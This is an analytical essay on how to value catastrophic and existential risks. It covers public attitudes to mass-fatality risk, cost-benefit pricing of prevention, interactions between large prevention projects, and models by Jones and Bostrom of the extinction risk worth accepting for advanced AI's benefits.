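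*Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott, 1982) reports the best-known contrary result. Participants compared the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of N with an independent 1/N risk of death for each member. With a group of 100, the second option has a 37% chance of killing nobody and a 26% chance of killing two or more. Of 118 participants, 100 accepted the certain death. But when Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin repeated the study, 42 of 53 participants preferred the independent risks. One of the other two results that showed aversion came from 22 senior French officials, some of whose answers may reflect their responsibility for local safety. The other came from a survey about nuclear power, which people dread more than road traffic.

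Some of the evidence for catastrophe acceptance is weaker than the count suggests. Keller and Sarin also described 100 islanders who each have a 15% chance of dying from a disease. A health officer can give everyone a small dose of serum, which lowers each person's risk to 10%, or give a double dose to the 50 northerners, which lowers their risk to 5% and leaves the southerners at 15%. Ten people die on average either way. All but one of the 53 participants chose to share the serum, which counts as catastrophe acceptance because it makes the number of deaths more variable. But the standard deviation is 3.00 deaths with sharing and 2.96 without, a difference that hardly anyone would notice. The participants' choices matched their judgments of fairness almost perfectly, so the study probably measured fairness.

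Wording can also reverse which option most people choose. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease that would kill 600 people and offered a choice between 400 deaths for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that everyone does. When the options mentioned deaths, 78% chose the gamble, but 72% chose the certain outcome when the same options mentioned lives saved. In a later version that gave both deaths and lives saved, 43% chose the certain outcome.

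The reviewers add that all these choices were hypothetical and that most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. They also discuss *psychophysical numbing*, the tendency to feel less about each additional death as the toll rises. If numbing explains the low exponents, then the exponents reflect a limit of human imagination, and few people would defend them as a considered judgment that later victims matter less. The studies undermine the claim that regulators must be catastrophe averse because the public is, but they give almost no guidance on how to score billions of deaths.

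### Sharing risk equally

Fairness can also conflict logically with catastrophe aversion. Keeney (1980) proved in *Equity and Public Risk* that anyone who scores risks only by the number of deaths and prefers to share risk equally must be risk-seeking about that number.

A case with two people shows why. Suppose Ann and Ben have independent chances p and q of dying. Let no deaths have a badness of 0, one death D(1) and two deaths D(2). The chance that both die is pq, and the chance that exactly one dies is p + q − 2pq, so the expected badness is:

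(p + q)·D(1) + pq·[D(2) − 2·D(1)]

Moving risk from Ann to Ben leaves p + q unchanged, but pq is largest when their risks are equal. A planner who prefers equal risks must therefore think that raising pq makes things better. This requires D(2) to be less than twice D(1), so the second death adds less badness than the first. Repeating the argument with other deaths in the background shows that the third adds less than the second, and so on.

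Suppose a regulator must choose between a 20% risk of death for Ann alone and independent 10% risks for Ann and one other person. If the regulator squares the number of deaths (α = 2), the expected harm is 0.20 for the first option and 0.18 + 0.01 × 4, or 0.22, for the second. The regulator would therefore put the whole risk on Ann to avoid a 1% chance that both die.

The theorem assumes that the risks are independent. In a case like Diamond's coin toss, where exactly one person dies either way, fairness and catastrophe aversion don't conflict, but a score that depends only on the number of deaths still can't favour the toss. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney and Winkler, 1985) therefore builds a utility model that includes the number of deaths, the fairness of people's chances and the fairness of the final outcome. Dutch regulators more crudely set one limit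 on large accidents and another on individual risk, at one in a million a year for anyone living near an installation.

Someone who judges risks ex post, by their final outcomes, can reject Keeney's premise. A person who has died gains nothing from having had the same odds as a neighbour, so on this view equal chances have no value in themselves and the planner can be catastrophe averse. But judging risks this way doesn't settle which attitude to take toward catastrophe. One example is the earlier choice between a 1% chance that everyone dies and an independent 1% risk for each person, with survival worth 1 and death 0.

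The economist Marc Fleurbaey's rule replaces each final outcome with the equal level of well-being that would be just as good, then averages those levels. If the rule uses square roots to give priority to the worse-off, the shared risk scores 0.99. With independent risks, 99% of people survive, so the average square root is 0.99, which is squared to give a score of 0.980. The shared risk scores higher because everyone lives or dies together. A different ex post rule, which takes the square root of the share of people who survive, also gives the shared risk 0.99 but gives the independent risks 0.995. Two planners who both care only about final outcomes can therefore disagree about whether a shared risk of extinction is better than independent risks of death.

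The second rule is closer to what most people who worry about extinction want, but it can rank an option higher even when it is worse for everyone. It ranks a 0.6% chance that everyone dies, which scores 0.994, below the independent 1% risks. Yet the 0.6% chance is safer for each person alive, and expected deaths are 50 million instead of 83 million. The ranking therefore violates the Pareto condition in Harsanyi's theorem. A planner could defend it by saying that extinction destroys something besides the people alive at the time, but then that loss should be a separate term in the sum.

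### From 99% to everyone

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that extinction involves one great loss, the destruction of humanity's future. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Schubert (2018), in *Psychology of existential risk*, explains that Parfit expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit himself thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because only the second would cause this loss.

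No reasonable exponent can represent the view that the last 1% of deaths matter more than the first 99%. For that, 0.99^α would have to be below one half, which requires an α of at least 69. Two deaths would then be about 6 × 10²⁰ times as bad as one. Raising the dollar value of each life doesn't help either, because it makes smaller losses worse in the same proportion as extinction. The judge Richard Posner, for example, valued the extinction of 12 billion people at $336 quadrillion, using an inflated $28 million for each life to reflect the horror of extinction.

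A linear sum can express Parfit's view if it includes future people. With 8.3 billion people alive, the first war kills 8.217 billion. The second kills another 83 million and also prevents F future lives. The additional loss from the second war is larger than the loss from the first if F exceeds 8.13 billion, and Bostrom's conservative estimate of F is 10¹⁶. The total loss jumps at extinction because the sum then includes these future lives, though each life still counts the same.

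The calculation assumes that the survivors of the first war would recover. Suppose instead that they have a chance r of dying out later. The loss from the first war is then 8.217 billion lives plus r·F, and the further loss from immediate extinction is 83 million lives plus (1 − r)·F. When F is very large, the second loss is larger only if r is below one half. Someone who shares all of Parfit's values could therefore consider the first loss larger if they thought that a world with 83 million survivors would probably never recover. The argument also depends on whether the future would be good and whether preventing people from existing is a loss. People who think it is not a loss have little reason to put a break in the scale.

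### Asking people about the last step

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested Parfit's prediction. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. The researchers chose 80% instead of 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first two or the last two. The table gives the share who chose the last two.

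| Version | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or 100% of people die | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| 80% or 100% of zebras die | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| 80% or 100% of people become sterile | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| People die, with a reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| People die, but any survivors' descendants reach a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

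Parfit was right about what most people think. The researchers conclude that participants focused on the victims and neglected the long term. The zebra version supports the claim about victims, since people presumably feel less strongly about dying zebras. The sterility version provides less clear evidence, because the increase in the US sample was not statistically significant.

The reminder is harder to interpret. Participants read that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future, which both drew their attention to the future and gave them new information about recovery. Some people who saw the plain version may have doubted that the surviving 20% would recover, and so disagreed with Parfit about the facts rather than about values. Participants may also have inferred from the reminder which answer the researchers expected. Even so, half of the British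 participants and most of the Americans chose the first step after reading it. In the utopia version, which stipulates both recovery and a wonderful future, between a quarter and a third of the public chose the first step.

More recent surveys suggest that people don't use a consistent scale for extinction. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that the median American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to reach 30% before prevention should be society's highest priority. The median Chinese answers were 15% and 40%. Hopelessness doesn't explain the high thresholds, since 92% of the Americans thought humanity could do something to lower the risk.

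In an experiment, researchers asked 1,000 Americans how likely human extinction would have to be for preventing it to become the highest priority. Half were first asked the same question about the death of everyone in a city of a million people. This lowered their median threshold for extinction to 9.5%, compared with 20% among the others, but didn't change how they would divide resources between preventing extinction and issues such as health care and education. Training in expected value didn't change participants' priorities either. Even 9.5% is far above the maximum of 0.012% for someone who ranked risks by expected deaths alone, since extinction would kill 8,300 times as many people as the loss of the city, and the threshold for the city can't be above 100%.

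## Pricing catastrophe prevention and adding up several risks

Governments can't use surveys about extinction to determine how much to spend on preventing it. Official analysts would normally start from the value of a statistical life, but that price is based on small risks and can mislead when the risk is large. Evaluating several large projects separately can also give conflicting results, even with ordinary utility functions and no fat-tailed distributions.

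### A small-risk price for a large risk

At $10 million per statistical life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from this figure and points out that it exceeds annual US output per person, about $85,000. The figure can still be reasonable, because the money buys decades of remaining life and people could pay over many years. But the $10 million estimate comes largely from data on workers who accept slightly more dangerous jobs for slightly higher pay. The Cato Institute, a US think tank, notes that these job risks reach only about 0.02% a year.

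Multiplying the price by a larger risk assumes that every dollar people give up hurts them equally. Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020) measured the resulting error in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths* by asking what share of one year's consumption Americans would give up to avoid the pandemic's deaths. They assumed a death rate of 0.81%, 14.5 lost years of life per victim, and a year of life worth six years of consumption. Multiplying the three gives 70.5% of a year's consumption.

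To see what the curvature of utility does to this figure, set consumption at 1 and relative risk aversion at 2, so that utility is a constant minus 1/c. If people keep a fraction λ of their consumption, they lose 1/λ − 1 in utility. Setting that loss equal to the linear price, α, gives λ = 1/(1 + α), so the share they would give up is:

α/(1 + α)

| Linear price, as a share of a year's consumption | Share people would give up |
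|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% |
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 38% | 28% |
| 70.5% | 41% |
| 179% | 64% |

The 38% row uses a lower death rate of 0.44%, which Hall and colleagues also considered plausible. The last row is the $100,000 payment, compared with average consumption of $56,000. If people could pay over ten years, they would give up 15% of their consumption each year, or about $85,000 in total. The linear price is therefore less misleading when people can pay over several years.

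The same price also fails when an analyst applies it to a whole country. Martin and Pindyck (2020) warn in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* that multiplying it by the population can easily give a total that exceeds the present value of everything the country will produce over the next 40 years. At $85,000 a year, 40 years of output per person comes to $3.4 million, about a third of the $10 million price per life. They also cite an estimate that people would pay only $447,000 to escape certain death, although the value per statistical life in the same data is $8.4 million.

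### Jones's model of AI risk

Jones replaces the multiplication with a choice. People divide their output between consumption, c, and spending on AI safety, x, to maximise:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))·β·V

Here δ(x) is the chance that AI causes extinction, V is the utility of the rest of people's lives if they survive, and β discounts it. Spending is at its best level when the last dollar spent on safety is worth as much as the last dollar consumed:

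u′(c) = −δ′(x)·β·V

As spending rises, each further dollar taken from consumption hurts more and each further dollar of prevention removes less risk.

In Jones's main case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years if nobody spends anything on prevention. Spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75%. Relative risk aversion is 2. Jones values a life at 180 years of consumption today, or about 120 after allowing for ten years of ageing and discounting, and gives no weight to future generations.

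Jones finds that people should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. This share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is half as large, and to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk can be removed. It rises to 29.5% if people also value one future generation as large as the present one.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations. The initial risk varied between 0 and 2%, the share of it that could be removed between 0 and 100%, the value of a life between $5 million and $15 million, and the time until the danger between 5 and 20 years. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. Jones concludes in the published chapter that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, even if future generations are given no value.

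The best spending is zero when the risk is small and prevention works badly. Jones gives an approximate condition:

ξ·T·WTP < 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that one year's output would remove, T is the number of years, and WTP is the value of removing all of that risk, measured in years of output. The main case gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, or prevention were a fifth as effective, the product would fall below 1.

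### A problem with the units

The factor of ten in that condition is hard to justify. Removing all the removable risk is worth 0.6 of a year's output. Spending a full year's output would remove half of that risk, so people would pay one year's output for safety worth 0.3 of a year's output. Even the first dollar, which removes the most risk, buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety.

Jones appears to count ten years of spending in calculating the fall in risk, but only one year of lost consumption in calculating the cost. Spending 15.8% for ten years would cost each person about $88,000 in consumption. It would lower the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million per statistical life.

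If the cost covers all ten years, the best level of spending in the main case is zero. Most of the simulations that gave positive spending would also give zero, so the finding about 1% of GDP doesn't follow from the stated assumptions. But the same corrected model supports heavy spending if the initial risk is higher. Some spending becomes worthwhile once that risk exceeds about 2.4%. At a 5% risk, one of the median answers in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the best level is 8.3% of GDP a year, and at a 10% risk it is 15.8%. Valuing one future generation makes spending about 5% of GDP worthwhile even at a 1% risk.

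Ignoring the curvature of utility in the model, and so treating every dollar of consumption as equally valuable, would raise the best level of spending at a 10% risk from 15.8% to 21%. This error is noticeable, but smaller than the effect of most of the other uncertain inputs.

In slides from August 2025, Jones said that spending a more modest sum, a third of 1% of GDP or about $100 billion, was straightforward to justify. At a 1% risk, spending that much is justified only if the first dollars of prevention are at least 2.4 times as effective as in the main case. They could easily be that effective, since nobody has measured how much risk such spending removes.

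### A linear case for US spending

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, keep the multiplication and apply it to a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. The measures include prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They estimate that the package would cost the US government less than $400 billion over a decade.

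They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, and assume that the package would lower its chance over the decade by 0.1 percentage points. With a world population below nine billion, that lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. The rest of the calculation is:

- 0.055% × 330 million Americans = 181,500 expected lives saved
- 181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion
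- $1.27 trillion discounted at 7% a year for ten years = $646 billion

The benefit is 1.6 times the cost, even with the lowest official value of a life and a high discount rate. About $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. With a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit exceeds $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

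Using the linear price matters little here. The $646 billion is about $1,960 per American, or 3.5% of a year's consumption. Correcting it with the formula above lowers the benefit-cost ratio from 1.62 to 1.56. In the more generous version, the ratio falls from 20 to 14, and the benefits still far exceed the costs.

The conclusion is much more sensitive to the assumed fall in risk. If the package lowered the risk by less than 0.062 percentage points, the cautious version would fail. To defend their figure, Shulman and Thornley imagine a large set of worlds that match the available evidence about ours. They judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. This explains what the claim means but isn't evidence for it. In Jones's main case, spending $400 billion would lower the risk by about 0.005 points. The two calculations cover different dangers,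 but Shulman and Thornley in effect assume that money is 20 times as effective at reducing risk.

Their case for preventing pandemics has a firmer basis, because it can rely on the cost of smaller disasters and doesn't require an estimate of the chance that five billion people will die. They cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad has a 1% chance of happening each year, cutting that chance by a fifth is worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost.

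A favourable ratio for the whole package also doesn't justify every part of it. Suppose half the money produced 90% of the benefit. In the cautious version, that half would return $581 billion for $200 billion, while the other half would return $65 billion for the same cost. A government should then fund only the first half, even though the whole package passes a cost-benefit test.

The answer also depends on who pays. The calculation leaves out everyone outside the United States, so a measure that cost $1 trillion for the same cut in risk would not be worth it for the US alone. Shulman and Thornley point out that it could still be worth it for a group of countries that shared the cost.

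### Why several good projects can make a bad plan

The analysis so far treats the rest of the economy as fixed. That is reasonable for a *marginal* change, which is too small to alter what a dollar is worth or how much other projects achieve. The US package costs about 1.4% of one year's output, spread over ten years. A *non-marginal* change is large enough to alter both the value of a dollar and the effects of other projects. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that analysts can't evaluate such changes one at a time.

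In their simplest example, two catastrophes will certainly strike in the future, and each will halve consumption. Society can prevent either one by giving up 35% of its consumption both now and later. Relative risk aversion is 2, so welfare is minus the sum of 1/c in the two periods:

| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
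| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Each project is worth its price when considered alone, because people facing both catastrophes would give up as much as 40% of their consumption to prevent one, and doing so costs only 35%. But they would give up only 60% to prevent both, rather than 80%. Once they have paid 40% for one project, they would give up at most 20 of the remaining 60 percentage points for the other, which is a third of what remains. That is less than the 35% price, so society should prevent exactly one of the two catastrophes.

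The value of preventing a catastrophe also depends on the dangers that remain. People would give up 33% to prevent one catastrophe if it were the only one coming, but 40% if the other were coming too. They would give up more because the other catastrophe would leave them poorer, making an extra unit of consumption worth more. This holds only if relative risk aversion is above 1. At lower values, having less consumption to protect matters more than the higher value of each unit.

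### Benefits add, costs multiply

Martin and Pindyck's full model has many kinds of catastrophe that strike at random and can recur. Each strike permanently removes a random fraction of consumption. Suppose people would permanently give up a fraction w of their consumption to prevent one kind of catastrophe, and doing so would actually cost a fraction τ. With relative risk aversion η above 1, define the benefit and cost in units of utility:

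B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1

K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

Society should choose the set of projects that maximises:

(1 + sum of the benefits B) / (product of all the terms 1 + K)

The benefits add because expected utility in the model equals a negative constant divided by a number D. Each kind of catastrophe lowers D by its own amount, regardless of the others, so preventing two kinds raises D by the sum of their amounts. The costs multiply because each project takes a share of the consumption left after paying for the others.

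Martin and Pindyck give an example with three catastrophes and η = 2. People would give up half of their consumption to prevent catastrophe X, and preventing it costs a third. They would give up three-eighths to prevent each of Y and Z, and preventing each costs a fifth. So B is 1 and K is 0.5 for X, while B is 0.6 and K is 0.25 for each of Y and Z.

| Prevent | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
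| Nothing | 1/1 | 1.00 |
| Y only | 1.6/1.25 | 1.28 |
| X only | 2/1.5 | 1.33 |
| X, Y and Z | 3.2/2.34 | 1.37 |
| X and Y | 2.6/1.875 | 1.39 |
| Y and Z | 2.2/1.5625 | 1.41 |

Each of the three projects passes its own test, and X is the best single choice. A government that started with X would then add Y, find that adding Z made things worse, and stop at 1.39. It would do better to prevent Y and Z but not X. The government can't find this answer with a simple ranking, so it has to compare whole sets of projects. With 20 catastrophes, there are more than a million sets.

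A project that costs at least as much as people would pay for it can still be excluded from the best set. If η is 1, the case of logarithmic utility, each project can be judged independently by comparing its cost with what people would pay for it. At very high values of η, society should prevent only one catastrophe.

Many small projects together can cause the same problem. Suppose society faces many dangers, and preventing each is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%. At η = 2, society should prevent 17 of them, at a total cost of 23% of consumption. At η = 3 it should prevent only nine, and at η = 4 only six.

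Martin and Pindyck also made rough estimates for seven real dangers: a severe pandemic, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Each is worth preventing when considered alone. At η = 2, society should prevent five of them and accept climate change and earthquakes. At η = 4, it should prevent climate change but accept bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. Climate catastrophe becomes more important because in the model it is rare but severe, and a higher η gives more weight to severe losses.

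These results are no guide to climate policy, because the authors call the inputs speculative and largely illustrative. For instance, they assume that a climate catastrophe has a 20% chance of occurring within 50 or 60 years, would lower consumption by 20% on average, and would cost 4% of consumption to prevent. The interdependence between projects also depends on how the model represents costs. If prevention lowered the growth rate of consumption instead of its level, and the analyst measured benefits the same way, it could again be possible to judge each project separately.

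The 2015 model always leaves survivors with some consumption, so extinction would change the interaction. Suppose two independent dangers each have a 10% chance of ending humanity. The chance of surviving both is 81%. Removing one danger raises that chance by nine percentage points, and removing the other then raises it by ten. Each project makes the other slightly more valuable, because preventing one extinction does little good if the other happens. Paying for both still makes consumption scarcer, so the two projects have to be evaluated together to see which effect is larger.

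### When the linear shortcut is accurate enough

For a single risk, if the linear price is a small share α of a year's consumption, it is too high by a proportion of roughly η·α/2, so the error grows with that share. With η = 2 and a life worth 180 years of consumption, the error is about 1% for a risk of one in 18,000 and 10% for one in 1,800. The Cato Institute reports a calculation by the economist James Hammitt that shows a similar pattern. A person who would give up $990 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk of death would give up $9,210 to avoid a risk ten times as large, 7% less than the linear price.

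When there are several projects, the size that matters is that of the whole programme. Adding a project to a set improves Martin and Pindyck's score only if its ratio of benefit to cost, B/K, exceeds 1 plus the sum of the benefits already in the set. At η = 2, if the existing projects are together worth 1% of consumption, a new one needs a ratio above 1.01, close to the usual threshold of 1. If they are worth 20% of consumption, it needs a ratio above 1.25, and if they are worth 50%, above 2.

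An analyst can also tolerate a large error when a project's benefits and costs are far apart. A project whose linear benefits are 20 times its costs will usually still pass a cost-benefit test after a correction of 30%, while one with a ratio of 1.05 may fail after a correction of 6%. But neither correction makes up for a poor estimate of how much risk the money removes.

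## Weighing the benefits of advanced AI against extinction

The calculations so far estimate how much people should pay to remove a danger. Anyone deciding whether to build more powerful AI must instead judge how much danger to accept in return for its benefits, because the same technology might make everyone far better off or kill them all. Two published models calculate a break-even risk, the chance of extinction at which going ahead is exactly as good as holding back. Both weight probabilities linearly, yet their break-even risks range from about 2% to 97%, mostly because their methods of valuing the benefits differ.

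### Faster growth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI would raise growth in consumption per person from 2% to 10% a year, but that switching it on carries a one-time chance, δ, of killing everyone at once. The journal version is *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024). Write W₀ for total welfare without AI and W_AI for total welfare if AI works. Death has a utility of zero, so AI is worth adopting if (1 − δ)·W_AI is greater than W₀. The break-even risk is therefore:

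δ* = 1 − W₀/W_AI

To make life better than death, Jones adds a constant, ū, to the usual utility function:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−η)/(1−η)

He chooses ū so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as Hall and colleagues did for the pandemic. If consumption today is 1 and relative risk aversion, η, is 2, then ū is 7 and a year of life today has a utility of 6. He discounts future utility by 2% a year, half of it to allow for deaths. The two totals are:

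W₀ = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325

W_AI = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 341.7

The first term in each line is what life would be worth with unlimited consumption, and the second subtracts what people lose because their consumption is limited. Faster growth shrinks the second term but can't raise the first. The break-even risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the mortality |
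|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The first row is close to logarithmic utility, which has no upper limit. With exactly logarithmic utility, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, an implication Jones finds unappealing. When η is 2, utility can never exceed 7, so even infinite consumption would raise the value of a year by only a sixth. In slides from 2025, Jones gives the acceptable risk as 33% for logarithmic utility and 2% or less when η is 2 or 3. In the working paper, it is 2% or less only when η is 3.

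All these figures are expected utilities. Someone who thinks it absurd to accept a 35% chance of extinction for faster growth can therefore keep expected value and choose a more curved utility function. But the acceptable risk then depends on how much people would gain from living standards far above any that exist, and we can learn little about that from ordinary financial risks.

The 33% comes from a version in which people choose how long to use the AI. Each year of use permanently raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. Another year is worthwhile if 10% of consumption is worth more than 1% of the value of a year of life. At first, a year of life is worth six years' consumption, so 1% of its value is 6% of a year's consumption, and people go ahead. As they get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years' consumption, and they should stop when it is worth ten.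 With logarithmic utility, that takes 40 years, by which time consumption is 55 times as high and the accumulated risk is 33%. When η is 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption 57% higher and an accumulated risk of 4%.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the comparison is 10% against 12% from the start, so people should never use the AI, even with logarithmic utility. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration and says the real uncertainty surely includes both.

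People with different incomes would also disagree about how much risk to accept, which a calculation based on average consumption does not show. When η is 2, someone with average consumption would start using the AI if the yearly risk was below 1.7%. Someone with half as much would accept up to 4%, and someone with twice as much only 0.8%.

### Longer lives

The last column of the table adds a medical benefit. If AI also cut mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year, life expectancy in the model would double to 200 years. At η = 3, the break-even risk then rises from 1.9% to 26.5%.

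Extra consumption only moves utility closer to its ceiling, but an extra year of life adds a full year's utility. Halving mortality lowers the discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which raises the discounted number of life-years from 50 to 67. If consumption never changed, the break-even risk would be 1 − 50/67, or 25%, whatever the value of η. Years gained through medicine and years lost to extinction are in the same unit, so the curvature of utility from consumption hardly matters.

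The value of a year of life also has little effect on the break-even risk when AI both speeds growth and halves mortality. At η = 2, doubling that value to 12 years of consumption lowers the break-even risk only from 29% to 27%, compared with a drop from 4.9% to 2.6% when AI only speeds growth.

Giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the break-even risk, depending on whether AI reduces mortality. If AI brings infinite consumption but no medical progress, Jones finds that a lower discount rate cuts the break-even risk at η = 2 from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the break-even risk from 30% to 91%, since all later generations would live longer too. Part of this increase comes from assuming a constant birth rate, under which fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In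 a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%.

These results compare using AI now with never using it. Suppose humanity would survive for another 100,000 years, and a safer method could double lifespans a century later. The delay would lose 0.05% of all the life-years in that future, so avoiding it would justify an extra risk of only about 0.05%, not 50%. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while the risk can still fall. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extends the model to cover pauses. According to a correction from August 2025, the original code found local optima instead of global ones, and with the corrected code, pausing is the better choice in some cases.

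### Counting years of life

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts years of life and leaves out consumption. He considers only people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting perspective. He compares launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

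In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence works, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability p of failure, launching raises life expectancy if:

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

p < 97.1%

This calculation is linear aggregation with the life-year as its unit. It uses the same formula as Jones's case of constant consumption, but life expectancy rises 35-fold instead of doubling, and there is no discounting. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33%.

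Bostrom later changes these assumptions, mostly in models that also include the timing of the launch. Applying the same changes to the simplest model shows how much each one matters. The last row uses the risk function from Buchak's theory instead of one of Bostrom's assumptions.

| How the calculation values life-years | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| Every year counts the same | 97% |
| Later years discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
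| 3% discount, and life after the launch is twice as good | 72% |
| The same, with concave utility | 61% |
| Concave utility alone | 93% |
| Risk weighting alone, with r(p) = p² | 83% |

Discounting has the largest effect because most of the benefit is centuries away. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, while a life expectancy of 40 years is worth 18. The break-even risk is 61% at a discount rate of 1.5% and 32% at 5%. Since the model already includes the chance of dying, the discount rate here reflects pure impatience. Many philosophers would deny that a year of life matters less because it comes later.

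Bostrom observes that few people would toss a coin to decide whether they die now or live twice as long. Drawing on studies in health economics, he uses a concave utility function that raises life-years to the power 0.74, which corresponds to a relative risk aversion of 0.26. Someone with this utility function would refuse the coin toss but accept a 40% chance of immediate death in exchange for a 60% chance of living twice as long, which still seems reckless.

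The curve also has no ceiling, so a long enough life would justify any risk short of certain death. If there were a ceiling, and 40 more years provided half of that maximum value, no lifespan would justify a risk of death above 50%. Bostrom considers a similar view, on which years beyond about 70 add little. He replies that people may hold it because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which successful AI would remove.

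### Launching now or later

In practice, developers could also wait and make the system safer. Suppose that safety research lowers the chance of failure, P, at a rate r. Let m₀ be today's death rate of 1/40 a year, and m₁ the later rate of 1/1,400. Waiting lowers the risk of failure by rP a year. It also costs people a chance m₀ a year of dying before the launch, which matters only if the launch would have succeeded. After a small credit, m₁, for the time people live while they wait, the best moment to launch is when:

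rP = m₀(1 − P) − m₁

P = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is 0.105 and the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 18.6%. That means waiting eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and about nine years if it starts at 50%. If research halves the risk every year, people should wait until it falls to 3.4%. If progress is very slow, an early launch is better, because people die while they wait and gain little safety.

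With a 3% discount rate, the best risk at which to launch falls from 18.6% to 15.1%. When Bostrom combines this discount rate with concave utility and a doubled quality of life, the best choice for someone who starts from a 50% risk is still to launch, after waiting 8.4 years, at a risk of 20.6%.

A more detailed version assumes that safety improves fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In one scenario, the technology is five years away and an immediate launch would carry a 20% risk. The best plan is to pause for about nine months after the system is ready. If the planner could also speed up development, the best launch date would be 3.7 years earlier than the default. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

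### Priority to the worse off

Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worse off favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick can't wait long and people with hard lives have less to lose. Under the formula, if research cuts the risk by 10% a year, someone with a life expectancy of 10 years should want to launch when the risk is 48%, while someone with 60 years should want to wait until it is 13%. Starting from a 50% risk, the first would wait about four months and the second almost 13 years.

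This reasoning is ex ante, because it identifies the worse off by their prospects before the launch. Giving priority to people with the worst final outcomes can instead weigh against haste, because the worst off may then be the young who die in a failed launch. Suppose a 30-year-old will die at 70 without superintelligence, live to 1,430 if it works, or die now if it fails. A planner who adds up expected years of life would accept a risk of failure of up to 97%. If the planner gives priority to shorter lives by taking the square root of each total lifespan, the limit falls to 91%.

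### Killing 97% of people

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of failure could instead stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. A reader objected that, under the simplest model, it would then be acceptable to kill 97% of people for certain to give the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, and notes that people who reject this equivalence might accept less risk.

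Each person faces the same odds either way, so Harsanyi's planner would have to be indifferent between the two. The reader added that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer the certain deaths, because some 250 million survivors could rebuild. But almost everyone would find the certain deaths horrifying, and the reader concluded that a 97% chance of extinction, which is worse, can't be acceptable either.

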